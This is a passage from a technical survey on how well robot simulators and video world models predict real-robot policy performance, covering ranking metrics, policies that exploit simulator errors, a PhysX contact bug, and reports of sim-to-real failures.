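| Average | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

REALM has the best average, but it isn't best for every purpose. When lighting and image quality were changed, GR00T N1.7 did best both on the real robot and in SIMPLER, while π0.5 did best in REALM.

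The small number of real trials limits how precisely anyone can rank the simulators. For each type of change, Wang and colleagues ran each policy only five times per task, or about 45 times across the nine tasks. At a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points for each policy's success rate and about 20 for the difference between two policies. The average MMRVs were 0.03 for REALM, 0.06 for VLA-Arena and 0.13 for SIMPLER, so many of the apparent ranking errors involve policies whose real order is in doubt. Wang and colleagues say their results are not a definitive ranking of simulators.

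They also asked whether policies fail for the same reasons in both worlds. For each policy, they compared its success rate S_d under change d with its best and worst rates across all the changes:

I_d = (S_best − S_d) / (S_best − S_worst)

Changes are scored from 0 (least harmful) to 1 (most harmful). On the real robot, unfamiliar objects scored 1.00, moved objects 0.68, reworded instructions 0.24 and altered images 0.01. REALM gave the same order. In VLA-Arena, moved objects scored 1.00 and unfamiliar objects only 0.30, so a team relying on it would probably have worked on the wrong weakness. These scores provide evidence about where policies fail, which a correlation between overall scores cannot.

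As with PolaRiS, a little training in the simulator improved agreement. After fine-tuning, REALM's average correlation rose from 0.79 to 0.88 and its MMRV fell from 0.030 to 0.015. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the policies became less sensitive to changes such as rewording, and the pattern of weaknesses matched reality less well than with no fine-tuning. Some π models got worse at stacking a cube, so the benefit came from a more representative test rather than better policies. Wang and colleagues found the best number by comparing with the same real trials, and it might differ for other policies.

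### Good rankings with wrong success rates

Fine-tuning may not be necessary if the reconstruction is good enough. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a simulated scene from one video. It separates the objects, generates a 3D shape for each, and uses a vision-language model to estimate mass and friction. For the evaluation, people also refined the objects' positions by hand. The researchers obtained an average correlation of 0.91 and an MMRV of 0.018 across seven tasks without adapting any policy to the simulator.

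They also publish the scores that make up those averages. Each entry below gives the real success rate followed by the simulated one, in percent. The correlation for the marker task also includes two policies that are not in the table.

| Task | π0 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in a cup | 40 / 40 | 92 / 88 | 28 / 28 | 0.995 |
| Stack dishes | 100 / 34 | 100 / 64 | 40 / 0 | 0.88 |
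| Throw away trash | 20 / 0 | 48 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0.91 |

The simulation gets nearly everything right for the marker. For the trash, the correlation is still 0.91, but π0.5 fails 96% of the time in simulation and only about half the time in reality. The last two correlations are based on only three policies each. Three pairs of unrelated random numbers would have a correlation of 0.88 or more about one time in six.

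Simulators can also overestimate how well a policy will work. In another experiment, Ranawaka and colleagues trained four policies for a two-armed robot entirely in simulation, with different amounts of variety in the objects. On the trash task, all four scored 97 or 98% in simulation, but on the robot they scored 0, 9, 45 and 28%. Nobody could have predicted the failures or picked the best policy from the simulated scores. As in the earlier randomization experiments, the simulated tests used conditions much like those in training.

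The researchers tried to improve agreement between simulated and real results on three long tasks by starting some simulated trials partway through, for example with a drawer already open. The average correlation for these tasks rose from 0.90 to 0.95, and π0's simulated success at storing a marker in the drawer rose from 4% to 52%, close to its real 48%. But the real robot also had to open the drawer, so the two success rates are for different tasks.

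SimFoundry's comparison with PolaRiS is harder to interpret. Ranawaka and colleagues rebuilt their own scenes in PolaRiS and found correlations averaging about 0.31 over six tasks. On the seventh, every policy scored zero in simulation, so the correlation was undefined. They left out co-training, which Jain and colleagues consider essential, because they wanted to test unmodified policies. The result is consistent with what Jain and colleagues found without co-training. It also suggests that a correlation published by one laboratory may not hold when another builds its own scenes with the same tool.

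A few real trials would be enough to correct a simulator that was wrong by the same amount for every policy and task. The errors in *DREAM* (2026) look correctable because no policy scores higher in simulation than on the robot, the correlations are 0.98 and 0.99, and MMRV is zero on both tasks. SimFoundry's errors look too uneven for this, since its simulated score for π0.5 is 4 points too low on one task and 44 points too low on another. Methods such as SureSim, which combine a few paired trials with many simulated ones, have to allow for this variation.

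Checking a success rate properly takes many real trials of the same policy. Sadjadpour, He and colleagues (2026) come closer to this than most studies in *Morphometric Imitation*. They trained one policy in simulation for each of ten kinds of object, then tested each policy on a real five-fingered robot hand, with ten trials on each of three objects of that kind. The hand succeeded in 89.3% of the 300 trials, compared with 93.8% in simulation. If the trials were independent, the margin of error on the real figure would be about 4 percentage points either way. It is probably somewhat wider, because trials with the same object tend to succeed or fail together.

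Overall success rates in simulation and reality match closely, but the rates for particular objects differ more. The rate for rings fell from 97% in simulation to 80% in reality, where two of the three examples were rolls of tape, much thinner than the bagel-shaped object used for training. The rate for cubes rose from 77% to 87%. Across the ten kinds of object, the correlation between simulated and real success is about 0.01. This is partly due to noise, since each real rate comes from 30 trials and the real rates range only from 80 to 100%. Even so, nobody could have used the simulated rates to predict which objects would cause trouble.

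### When the real order is uncertain

The real trials can also be the reason that simulated and real results rank policies differently. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-HLM*, tested two policies that make a humanoid walk to a table, pick up a banana and put it in a basket. One was trained on 100 real demonstrations and the other on 100 simulated ones. In real trials, the policy trained on real demonstrations had one more success, with 8 of 20 against 7 of 20. In simulation, it succeeded in 31 of 100 trials and the other policy in 39 of 100.

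Yang and colleagues conclude that similar success rates don't guarantee the same ranking. This is true in general, but their data cannot show that the simulator ranked these policies wrongly. The order on real robots depends on a single trial, and even the 8-point difference in simulation could be due to chance. Each policy did relatively better in the environment it was trained in. This might be a real effect, but finding out would take many more trials.

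*YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) reports that simulation and reality agreed on the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the policies' success rates were 40% and 35% in reality but 37.5% and 73.75% in simulation. MMRV for this pair is only 0.05 because the real success rates are so close. Li and colleagues intended the measure to penalize such reversals lightly, but it also doesn't reflect that the simulation overestimated the second policy's success rate by nearly 39 percentage points.

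With only three policies, r can be close to 1 even when the simulation ranks two of them in the wrong order. This happens if those two are almost equal on the robot and the simulation clearly separates them from a third that is much worse. *AnyRank* (2026) reanalyzes comparisons of three policies from the Toyota Research Institute. Across six such comparisons, the correlations range from −0.55 to 0.997. In the one with the highest correlation, 50 trials were not enough to tell two of the policies apart.

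One remedy is to check first whether the real trials are enough to rank the policies. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) does this for two policies on five tasks by resampling the real results. The policies could be ranked confidently on only two tasks. Two reconstructions of the scenes both agreed with the real ranking on one of these tasks and both disagreed with it on the other, so the paper does not report MMRV. The company Kaedim paid for the real trials, but a separate firm, Robocurve, ran and graded them. More studies should probably publish this kind of result, even without a headline number.

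### Policies inside video models

A learned simulator can replace the scanned scene with generated video that the policy reacts to. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) does this with Google's robot policies and its video generator, Veo. Jain and colleagues count this among several promising results in relatively narrow settings. They tried an open model, Ctrl-World, in their own more varied scenes, with human judges. Objects often changed implausibly when the robot touched them, and MMRV was 0.23.

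*ProWorld* (2026) reports similar trouble with Ctrl-World, whose correlation with real success was 0.33 over 12 policy–task pairs. ProWorld's own model reached 0.95. The line fitted to its results is more informative than the correlation. Before the researchers added recordings of failures to the training data, the line was

simulated success = 0.76 × real success + 18.4

with both in percent. A policy that always fails would therefore get a score of about 18%. With the failure recordings, this fell to about 11%. The correlation hardly moved, from 0.93 to 0.95, although the change matters a good deal to anyone looking for bad policies.

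*DreamTrue* (2026) describes the likely cause, which is that the video models it used as baselines often generated a completed task even after a failed grasp. Its own training method reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The researchers measured this error against a physics simulator, so the result does not show how closely either model matches a real robot.

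*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for six policies, with 90 sessions each. Its model generates a video from the first image and the whole sequence of actions, and GPT-5 judges whether the task succeeded, so the policy never reacts to a generated image. This is a useful test of whether the model can predict the result of known actions, but a new policy would first need another source of images to act on. The 0.983 is therefore not comparable with ProWorld's 0.95, because in ProWorld the policy had to respond to the model's mistakes.

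*GigaWorld-1* (2026) states that a video model should preserve the ranking, success prediction and risk profile of a set of policies, but its central measure, the correlation between real and predicted success rates, captures the ranking much better than the other two. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new one that reaches unfamiliar states or exploits an error in the model. Physics engines have the same weakness, and a policy trained in one has had millions of attempts to find its errors.

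## Audits of simulator errors and of policies that exploit them

*Simulator exploitation* occurs when a policy scores well by relying on an error in the simulator. It doesn't take any cunning on the policy's part. Write the simulated score of policy π as its real score plus an error:

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π)

Training searches for the policy with the highest J_sim, so a large positive e helps a policy as much as real skill does. Suppose 1,000 candidate policies each succeed half the time on the real robot, and the simulator adds an independent random error to each success rate, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The simulator is unbiased for any one policy, but the best of the 1,000 will score about 66% in simulation, and the best of a million would score about 74%.

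Actual training makes this worse because it doesn't pick candidates at random. Once an action earns an undeserved reward, the training program tries more actions like it, while it steers away from errors that penalize the policy. An error too rare to show up in ordinary use of the simulator can therefore account for most of a trained policy's score.

### Evolved creatures and sliding robots

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects early examples of evolved behavior that exploits simulator errors. In 1994, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of blocks, keeping those that swam fastest. Some of them twitched small body parts and moved through the water at impossible speeds. The simulator used the Euler method, which updates each position with the old velocity. For a part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, each step of this method multiplies the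 energy by 1 + (ωh)², where ω is the frequency in radians per second and h is the length of the step in seconds. With steps of 1/120 of a second, a part swinging once every two seconds gains 9% in energy each second. A part swinging twice a second almost quadruples its energy in the same time, so selecting for speed favors fast twitching.

In later work by Cheney and colleagues, the simulator saved computation by taking longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells, the lowest of which sank into the ground during a long step. The simulator then pushed those cells out, and the repeated pushes carried the creatures across the floor. In 1997, Feldt evolved controllers for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The winning controllers braked so violently that the force value became too large for the computer to store and rolled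 over to zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

Other famous cases from the same collection do not exploit simulator errors. When Sims rewarded speed over the ground, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. A tall, rigid object would also fall over in reality, so the fault was in the scoring rule, and a more accurate simulator would not have exposed it.

In Habitat, a simulator for robots that navigate through scanned buildings, a robot that hits a wall slides along it by default. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) found that trained policies exploited this sliding to take shortcuts. The score rewards short routes, and Habitat measured each move as a straight line from its start to its end, even if the line went through a wall. As a result, some routes were measured as shorter than the shortest possible route. The researchers also tested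 policies on LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot that stops when it touches a wall.

The researchers scanned a laboratory room in three layouts and tested nine policies in a total of 405 runs in simulation and 405 on the robot. With sliding on, nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. Turning sliding off for the test raised the correlation between simulated and real success from 0.18 to 0.844. The correlation for the score that also counts route length rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of policy pairs ranked in the wrong order by the simulation fell from 9 to 5 out of 36.

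These figures are somewhat flattering, because Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of sliding and motor noise and chose the best one using the same real runs. Their results are also milder than their claim that policies that rely on sliding fail disastrously in the real world. The three policies trained with sliding scored 0.58 to 0.64 for route length on the robot, within the range of 0.33 to 0.74 for the six trained without it. The three trained with sliding also trained without motor noise, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding. Sliding mainly distorted the simulated test, where these three policies scored 0.70 to 0.80 with sliding on and 0.44 to 0.64 with it off.

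*Out of the Box* (2021), a later study on the same robot, observed the behavior directly. It reports that policies trained with Habitat's default settings tend to get stuck when they try to slide along real walls. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) reports that sliding is still on by default. Most researchers turn it off, but it was on in one of the published codebases the paper checked.

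### A learned simulator that almost never imagined a fall

Policies can also exploit learned simulators, whose errors are harder to trace and correct. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examined the Robotic World Model, a published network that simulates the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The network takes the last 32 states and joint commands, predicts the state 1/50 of a second later, and uses that prediction as input for the next one. Policies train on simulated runs of 100 steps, or two seconds.

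Singh rebuilt the network, confirmed that its outputs matched the released code exactly, and trained new copies on the only recording the original authors had released, 200 seconds of simulated trotting. Singh then trained policies inside these copies and tested them in a hand-built MuJoCo model of the robot. The audit used no hardware, so the MuJoCo model stood in for the real robot. The main reason to trust this model is that the original authors' walking policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes when run in it.

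Policies trained in three rebuilt simulators earned average predicted rewards of 3.8 to 5.1, compared with 2.1 for a policy trained in the released copy. The rebuilt simulators predicted falls in at most 0.2% of episodes, but their policies fell in all 80 episodes in the MuJoCo model. The policy trained in the released copy, which had the lowest predicted reward, fell in only 10%.

Much of this happened because the recording contains no falls. Even when Singh gave the rebuilt simulators the true motion leading up to a fall, they predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. Training then led the policies into situations the recording didn't cover. Their imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the authors' walking policy. In the equation above, e(π) was large and positive for these policies.

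More data didn't solve the problem. Singh generated 6 million time steps in MuJoCo, including clumsy and random motion, and trained new simulators from scratch. One of them predicted unseen MuJoCo data better than the released copy did at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But the authors' walking policy fell in 39% of episodes inside it, compared with none inside the released copy, so the new simulator overestimated how often a policy that walks well would fall. Singh attributes part of the problem to two mistakes in training the new simulators.

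For the last experiment, Singh fine-tuned the released copy on MuJoCo data in small amounts, producing 18 versions. All 18 predicted the MuJoCo robot's motion better than the released copy at one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced failing policies. At the original learning rate, 20 training steps were enough to cause such failures. The three versions with the lowest one-step error all produced failing policies, as did the three with the lowest eight-step error.

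Singh doesn't know why a more accurate simulator would train worse policies. One clue is that only 2 of the 18 versions improved at 100 steps, the length of run used in training. A simulator can predict single steps well and long runs badly because each prediction builds on the errors in earlier ones. In a separate comparison, simulators trained to predict only one step ahead were slightly more accurate at one step but had 2.6 times the error after two seconds. However, the 100-step error didn't reliably predict how well the policies walked either. The rank correlation was 0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.65.

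The most promising check was to run the authors' walking policy in each version of the simulator. How well it followed speed commands correlated with how well newly trained policies walked (rank correlation of about 0.8). The correlation may reflect only how far each version had moved from the released copy, since they all descend from it. A team building its first simulator would also have no trusted policy to run. Training was short, so even the policies that counted as walking often fell.

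### A simulator that threw the can out of the basket

Simulator errors can also make a competent policy fail. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode from RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. A policy called LingBot-VA puts a can in a basket and lets go. In one 4-millisecond physics step, the can accelerates from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although the robot is not touching it. The can flies out of the basket, and the benchmark records a failure.

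This is a contact artifact, and it is hard to diagnose from video because it happens between two camera frames. The researchers built a tool, SimuGuard, that attaches to a benchmark and works as follows:

1. It records the motion and contacts of every object at every physics step.
2. It flags an object that suddenly speeds up just after a contact. It drops the flag if a fall from that height, or a moving object that was carrying it, could explain the speed.
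3. It replays the episode by rebuilding the scene and applying the recorded motor commands from the start. The replay matches the original bit for bit. Restarting from a saved state in the middle of a contact does not, and objects end up millimeters to centimeters away.
4. It repeats the replay with one setting changed 0.1 seconds before the artifact. Everything up to that moment is identical, so any difference in the outcome comes from the change.

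In the artifacts on the can task, the PhysX engine typically reported that the can and the basket wall overlapped by 21.5 mm. In most of the episodes that the researchers traced, the two pieces were not touching at all, and the typical gap was 15 mm. The engine looks for the closest points of two shapes by building small triangles and discards any triangle that it considers too thin to use. PhysX 5.3.1 discards a triangle with edges ab and ac if

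|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

with lengths in meters. For a right triangle with two equal legs of length L, the left side is L⁴, so the engine discards every such triangle with legs under about 1.9 cm. Pieces of a thin basket wall are about that size. The search can then stop too early and return a false overlap, which the engine removes in a single step. Moving an object 21.5 mm in 4 milliseconds requires a speed of 5.4 m/s.

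PhysX 5.4.0 lowers the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, which corresponds to legs of about 0.35 mm. The researchers ran the engine's contact code on the recorded positions and reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced. With the new threshold they got none, and four real contacts kept their correct depth.

Changing this one constant raised LingBot-VA's success on five container tasks from 89 to 98 of 100 new episodes and reduced the number of episodes with an artifact from 12 to 0. On 39 other tasks, it succeeded in 719 of 780 episodes with the change and 721 without it. The obvious workaround, a PhysX setting that limits how fast overlapping objects separate, is less safe. The PhysX documentation recommends it for objects that start out overlapping, but leaving it on for whole episodes cut LingBot-VA's success at putting an object in a basket from 90% to 50%.

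The bug had also affected which scenes the benchmark used. RoboTwin first runs a scripted demonstration in each scene and skips the scene if the demonstration fails. On the can task it skipped 22 scenes, and the demonstration had an artifact in 16 of them.

Zhou and colleagues then compared five models in both versions of the engine and on a real two-armed robot, after fine-tuning each model on real demonstrations:

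| Model | Original engine (of 100) | Repaired engine (of 100) | Real robot (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 89 | 98 | 24 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 86 | 98 | 23 |
| LingBot-VLA | 82 | 95 | 21 |
| HyVLA | 90 | 94 | 20 |
| StarVLA | 60 | 71 | 10 |

The repair raised the rank correlation with the real robot from 0.40 to 0.97, mostly because HyVLA dropped from first place to fourth. This is encouraging, but the evidence that the repair fixes the ranking is much weaker than the evidence that it fixes the physics. Apart from StarVLA, neighboring models differ by only one or two successes on the real robot. HyVLA also succeeded in 196 of 200 further episodes in the repaired engine. Counting those, its success rate is 97%, which puts it ahead of LingBot-VLA and lowers the correlation to about 0.87.

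Simulator artifacts don't explain every disagreement between simulated and real results. On RoboDojo, another benchmark that runs on PhysX, removing them left the ranking of eight models unchanged, and the rank correlation with real success stayed at 0.81. Artifacts were rare on two benchmarks that use MuJoCo, affecting 2 of 400 episodes on one and 5 of 300 on the other.

A person still needs to check SimuGuard's flags. Reviewers agreed with 37 of 40 flags on the can task, but only about 3 in 10 were real errors on RoboDojo, and a similar share on RoboLab, a third PhysX benchmark. In the unflagged episodes they checked, reviewers found one clear miss, a remote control that stuck to an open gripper. An object that moves along with the hand never speeds up suddenly, so the researchers had to write a separate rule for this error.

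### Engines compared with measured impacts

SimuGuard can show that a contact is false, but it cannot show whether a genuine contact produces the right motion. That takes recordings of real collisions. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, used 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They started each simulated toss from the measured position and velocity, then searched for the friction, stiffness and damping that made each engine match the recordings best. These are the average errors that remained:

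| Engine | Best-fitting friction coefficient | Position error | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 0.10 | 1.4 cm | 16.5° |
| Bullet | 0.36 | 1.5 cm | 16.5° |
| MuJoCo | 0.22 | 2.5 cm | 21.7° |

The researchers measured a friction coefficient of 0.18 by tilting the surface, but none of the engines simulated the motion most accurately with that value. In an engine, the coefficient partly compensates for other approximations, so a value fitted in one engine may be wrong in another.

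The engines reproduced low-bounce collisions surprisingly well but generally failed to reproduce bouncing. This cube was an easy case, since it leaves the table at only about an eighth of its impact speed. The figures also come from carefully fitted engines, but Acosta and colleagues note that roboticists often choose contact stiffness to make the simulation run fast.

They repeated the exercise with 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot, in Drake and MuJoCo. They fed the measured motor torques into the simulation and compared the simulated and real motion in the 50 milliseconds around each landing. Both engines reproduced the overall motion, but many contact settings fitted about equally well, so the researchers could not tell from the landings which setting was right. They think that errors in the robot model, such as its spring constants, limited the accuracy more than the contact settings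 did.

No engine performs best in every test. MuJoCo had the largest errors on the cube, but PhysX did much worse when Zhou and colleagues placed a can in 300 positions in a basket, with the can and basket overlapping in nearly all of them. The can flew out in 91% of cases in PhysX and 5% in MuJoCo. The settings also mattered. MuJoCo's rate rose to 42% when the team shortened the time over which it resolves an overlap from 20 to 8 milliseconds.

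Collisions during a controlled task are harder to compare. When a robot arm strikes an object, the arm vibrates, the contact points don't all touch at once, and the controller starts correcting immediately, so the velocities just after impact differ on every repetition. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) tests the simulator indirectly by giving the controller a predicted post-impact velocity and measuring how much the controller corrects. The correction should be smallest when the prediction is right, so engineers can check a predicted impact without a clean velocity measurement.

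### Which checks find which errors

Single-step error was misleading when Singh compared simulators, but it is still useful for finding timing mistakes. Singh noticed that the released evaluation code fed each joint command to the network one step late. This raised the error of predictions one step ahead by 55% but made no clear difference to predictions 100 or more steps ahead, so only the short test would have revealed it.

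| Check | Can find | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predict recorded motion one step ahead | Late commands | Errors that build up over a run |
| Predict long recordings | Errors that build up | Situations that nobody recorded, such as falls |
| Match measured impacts | Wrong friction, stiffness or bounce | False contacts between complicated shapes |
| Look for unexplained speed at every physics step | Objects that the engine throws | Sliding along walls, objects stuck to a gripper |
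| Run a trusted policy or scripted demonstration | A simulator in which competent behavior fails | Errors in states that the trusted policy never reaches |
| Train a policy, then test it in another engine or on hardware | Simulator exploitation | Errors that both test environments share |

The measure of success also needs checking. In Singh's audit, policies from two badly damaged simulators never fell in the MuJoCo model, because they stood still. They ranked third and fourth of nine on the original reward, so Singh had to introduce a score that gives almost no credit for standing still.

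Auditors should examine successes as closely as failures. Nineteen of LingBot-VA's successful episodes on the container tasks contained an artifact, and in some the can flew up and landed back in the basket. When Zhou and colleagues replayed all 19 with the ejection slowed down, 10 failed. Implausibly good results deserve particular suspicion. Feldt looked for a bug because evolution had found nearly perfect aircraft brakes almost at once. A route shorter than the shortest possible one is a similar warning sign, and auditors can detect it without testing on a robot.

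## Reports of behavior that worked in simulation and failed on the robot

A failure report starts with a robot doing something its simulator did not predict, and works back to the cause. The most informative reports also describe a repair, because if correcting the suspected cause restores the behavior, the diagnosis was probably right.

### A humanoid that fell when told to walk backward

Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, set out to correct a simulator with recordings from the real robot. Comparing the two moment by moment works badly for legged robots, because tiny differences at the start quickly make two walks diverge. They instead compare how often each joint takes each position, regardless of when. For one joint, they sort n simulated positions x and n real positions y from smallest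 to largest and add up the differences:

W = Σ |x₍ᵢ₎ − y₍ᵢ₎|

They average this over the joints, and do the same for joint speeds and for the policy's commands. To minimize the total, a search program then adjusts small neural networks that add a corrective torque at each joint. Finally, they train the policy further in the corrected simulator.

Researchers trained the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, to walk on its hind legs. In simulation it hardly drifted, but on hardware, a command to walk 2 m sideways in four seconds left it 1.2 m too far forward. Using about four minutes of recordings, they reduced that error to 0.2 m. Most other commands improved too, although the robot drifted more than before when turning in one direction.

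The same method failed on Digit, Agility Robotics' humanoid. The real Digit became unstable and fell whenever the researchers commanded it to walk backward. The recordings therefore contained no valid backward walking, and the search found no correction that reproduced the falls in simulation. Policies trained further in the adapted simulator failed on the real robot as the original policy had.

Adding the falls to the data doesn't solve this. A robot that has lost its balance can fall in many ways, and its policy issues erratic commands as it falls because such states were rare in training. The search can also match the recordings by making the simulated robot fall for an unrelated, physically impossible reason. Any policy trained in that simulator would learn to avoid that cause instead of the real one.

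In another Go2 experiment, Dao and Fern tied a spring to one rear leg, after which the robot could no longer walk sideways at 1 m/s in one direction. It could still do so more slowly, and a policy retrained on recordings of those slower steps completed the 4 m walk with an error of about 20 cm. Digit had no slower version of backward walking to learn from, though nobody has established why it fell. This kind of correction seems to need a robot that can still partly perform the behavior, and it helps least where the simulator is most wrong.

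### A puck that would not reach the edge

Missing data also explains much of a failure that Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*. A Franka robot arm had to push a puck 7.5 cm wide from the center of a surface to its edge. The policy received only the horizontal coordinates of the gripper and the puck, and chose a small movement eight times a second. It failed on the real arm even though the researchers had randomized the table's friction during training and added noise to the puck's position.

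The usual remedy is to continue training on the robot. The researchers did this in six runs of about 90 minutes each, and none solved the task. In six other runs, they collected the data with 15 policies that they had trained in simulation to behave differently from one another while still earning some reward for the task. These policies were better at getting the puck to move, and all six runs ended with a policy that solved the task. If the source of the data made no difference, a split this clean in favor of the new method would happen about once in 900 times.

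Wagenmaker and colleagues construct an example of how ordinary retraining can get stuck. A large reward lies at the end of a long sequence of correct moves, but the simulator underestimates the chance of receiving it, so the best policy in simulation never starts the sequence. If that policy runs on the real system with occasional random moves, it can complete the sequence only by luck, and the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. A policy trained to explore can complete the sequence without relying on luck and reveal the simulator's error.

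They also state a standard guarantee for transferring a policy directly. Let ε be the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real world give to any outcome of one step. Over H steps with a reward of at most 1 each, the policy that is best in simulation falls short of the best real policy by at most

2H²ε

For a 45-step puck trial, the bound guarantees nothing once ε passes 1/90, because it then exceeds the largest possible total reward. A simulator that predicts one exact position and is always off by a millimeter already has ε = 1. The paper's guarantee for exploration also needs a small ε, so only the experiment supports using the method on the puck.

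The repair worked without revealing which physical error had caused the failure. Because the repaired policy had learned from the real table, the original policy's simulated scores are weak evidence of how well it performs. The repair also depended on mistakes being harmless. A puck can miss the edge for an hour and a half without damage, but a humanoid cannot safely learn to walk backward by repeatedly falling over.

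### Two programs with the same simulated score

Choi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *HuGo*, had a large language model write the program that tells a humanoid where to walk and where to move its hands. A learned policy turns those instructions into joint commands. For each of two tasks, they took the three programs that scored highest in simulation and ran each one 15 times on a Unitree G1:

| Task | Program | Simulation (of 100) | Robot (of 15) |
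|---|---|---|---|
| Push a button | A | 90 | 14 |
| | B | 90 | 3 |
| | C | 79 | 11 |
| Lift a box | D | 78 | 10 |
| | E | 70 | 3 |
| | F | 64 | 1 |

Programs A and B had the same score in simulation, so a team could not have used that score to choose between them. For the box, the simulation ranked the programs correctly, but its scores span only 14 percentage points, while the real success rates span 60.

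Program B walked to the button correctly, but its hand stopped a few centimeters short. This never happened in simulation, so more testing there would not have found it. The researchers gave the language model recordings of the real attempts. The model added a margin to the target so that the hand would push farther in, then enlarged the margin and lengthened the press. The success rate rose from 20% to 50%, then 60%, then 90%.

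The overall improvement is too large to be luck, but the final 90% success rate is uncertain because it comes from only ten trials. Nine successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 55% to almost 100%. The researchers also kept a change whenever it scored higher than the previous version, even though the step from 50% to 60% was only one extra success.

The box slipped out of the robot's hands during the lift more often than it did in simulation. Choi and colleagues attribute the slipping to the underlying learned policy, which has trouble keeping enough force on the box. They suggest replacing that policy but did not test a replacement on the robot.

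### RoboDojo's rankings and unsafe motions

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 robot policies on 42 simulated tasks and ten of those policies on 18 real tasks, using three types of two-armed robot. Each of the ten had 180 real trials, and the best, π0.5, succeeded in 23 (12.8%). People controlling the same robots remotely succeeded every time, so the hardware could do the tasks.

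The order of the ten policies changed between simulation and reality, most of all for InternVLA-A1, which was eighth in simulation and second on the robots. X-VLA went from second to fifth. The rank correlation over all ten success rates is about 0.63. (Zhou and colleagues' figure of 0.81 for this benchmark covers eight models.)

The real tasks differ from the simulated ones, and the researchers trained the policies for them on real demonstrations, so these changes don't show that the simulator was wrong. The rankings also depend on few successes. InternVLA-A1 placed second with 13, all from three of the 18 tasks and seven of them from stacking bowls. The next three policies had eight, seven and six.

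On the real robots, several policies jittered, swung back and forth or repeated actions that had no effect. One called DM0 often moved so erratically that people had to watch it closely or intervene. It failed all 180 real trials and succeeded in only 0.05% of simulated ones, so the simulation correctly predicted that it would perform badly. But a score near zero doesn't show whether a robot will stand still or thrash about. The researchers also saw jitter in simulation, where it could lower a score but not damage anything.

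### Causes and the evidence for them

A repair is more likely to work if engineers know the kind of error. Dao and Fern showed this by planting known faults in a second simulator that stood in for the robot. When the fault was a spring on one joint, adjusting only friction and rotor inertia produced policies that performed far worse than the original. When the fault was wrong friction and inertia, a flexible neural network did not help, because it had too many settings for the search to tune.

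**Actuation and delay.** Program B's short reach is the best-supported case, since a correction aimed at the reach fixed most of it. The Go2's drift is weaker evidence. A corrective torque reduced the drift, but Cha and colleagues' equation shows that wrong masses or ground contact can also act like an extra torque at the joints, so the network could have been compensating for any of these. Chen and colleagues list delay among the possible causes of RoboDojo's failures on the real robot, but they did not test it separately.

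**Contact.** Contact failures include the slipping box and those caused by errors in the simulated objects themselves. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) describes paired trials in which GR00T N1.7 dropped an object into a bin in 9 of 9 simulated episodes but only 3 of 9 real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily knocked it out of place. Weighing the real bin before the trials could have revealed this error.

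**Perception.** None of these cases establishes perception as the cause, but most of the experiments could not have shown a perception failure because of how they were set up. The G1 got its positions from a motion-capture system, the Go2 policy used no camera, and the Franka policy received coordinates instead of images. RoboDojo's policies do use cameras, and its researchers name image noise and camera calibration as possible causes. In the PolaRiS tests, which used camera-based policies, images seemed to matter more than physics.

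The real recordings of Digit contained no backward steps. The humanoid TOCABI, whose training also lacked some states, walked well on a laboratory floor but fell on a soft mat. Better measurement of the states already in the data would not have helped either robot.

**The wrong success criterion.** A simulator can correctly predict whether a robot will complete a task, while its score leaves out important aspects of how the robot does it. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that a policy may still place objects accurately on the real robot while exceeding force limits, or still avoid collisions but with no room left to recover from a mistake. Neither problem would change the success rate.

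One remedy is to change the score. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, train policies with the reward

R = success + λq

where success is 0 or 1, q is a quality score between 0 and 1, and λ is less than 1, so that a clumsy success still beats a graceful failure. In their main experiments, q depends on the largest force the robot applies to anything other than the target object. They report that the method suppressed a shortcut that had earned reward in simulation, and that the cleaner behavior carried over to a real robot.

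### What failure reports leave out

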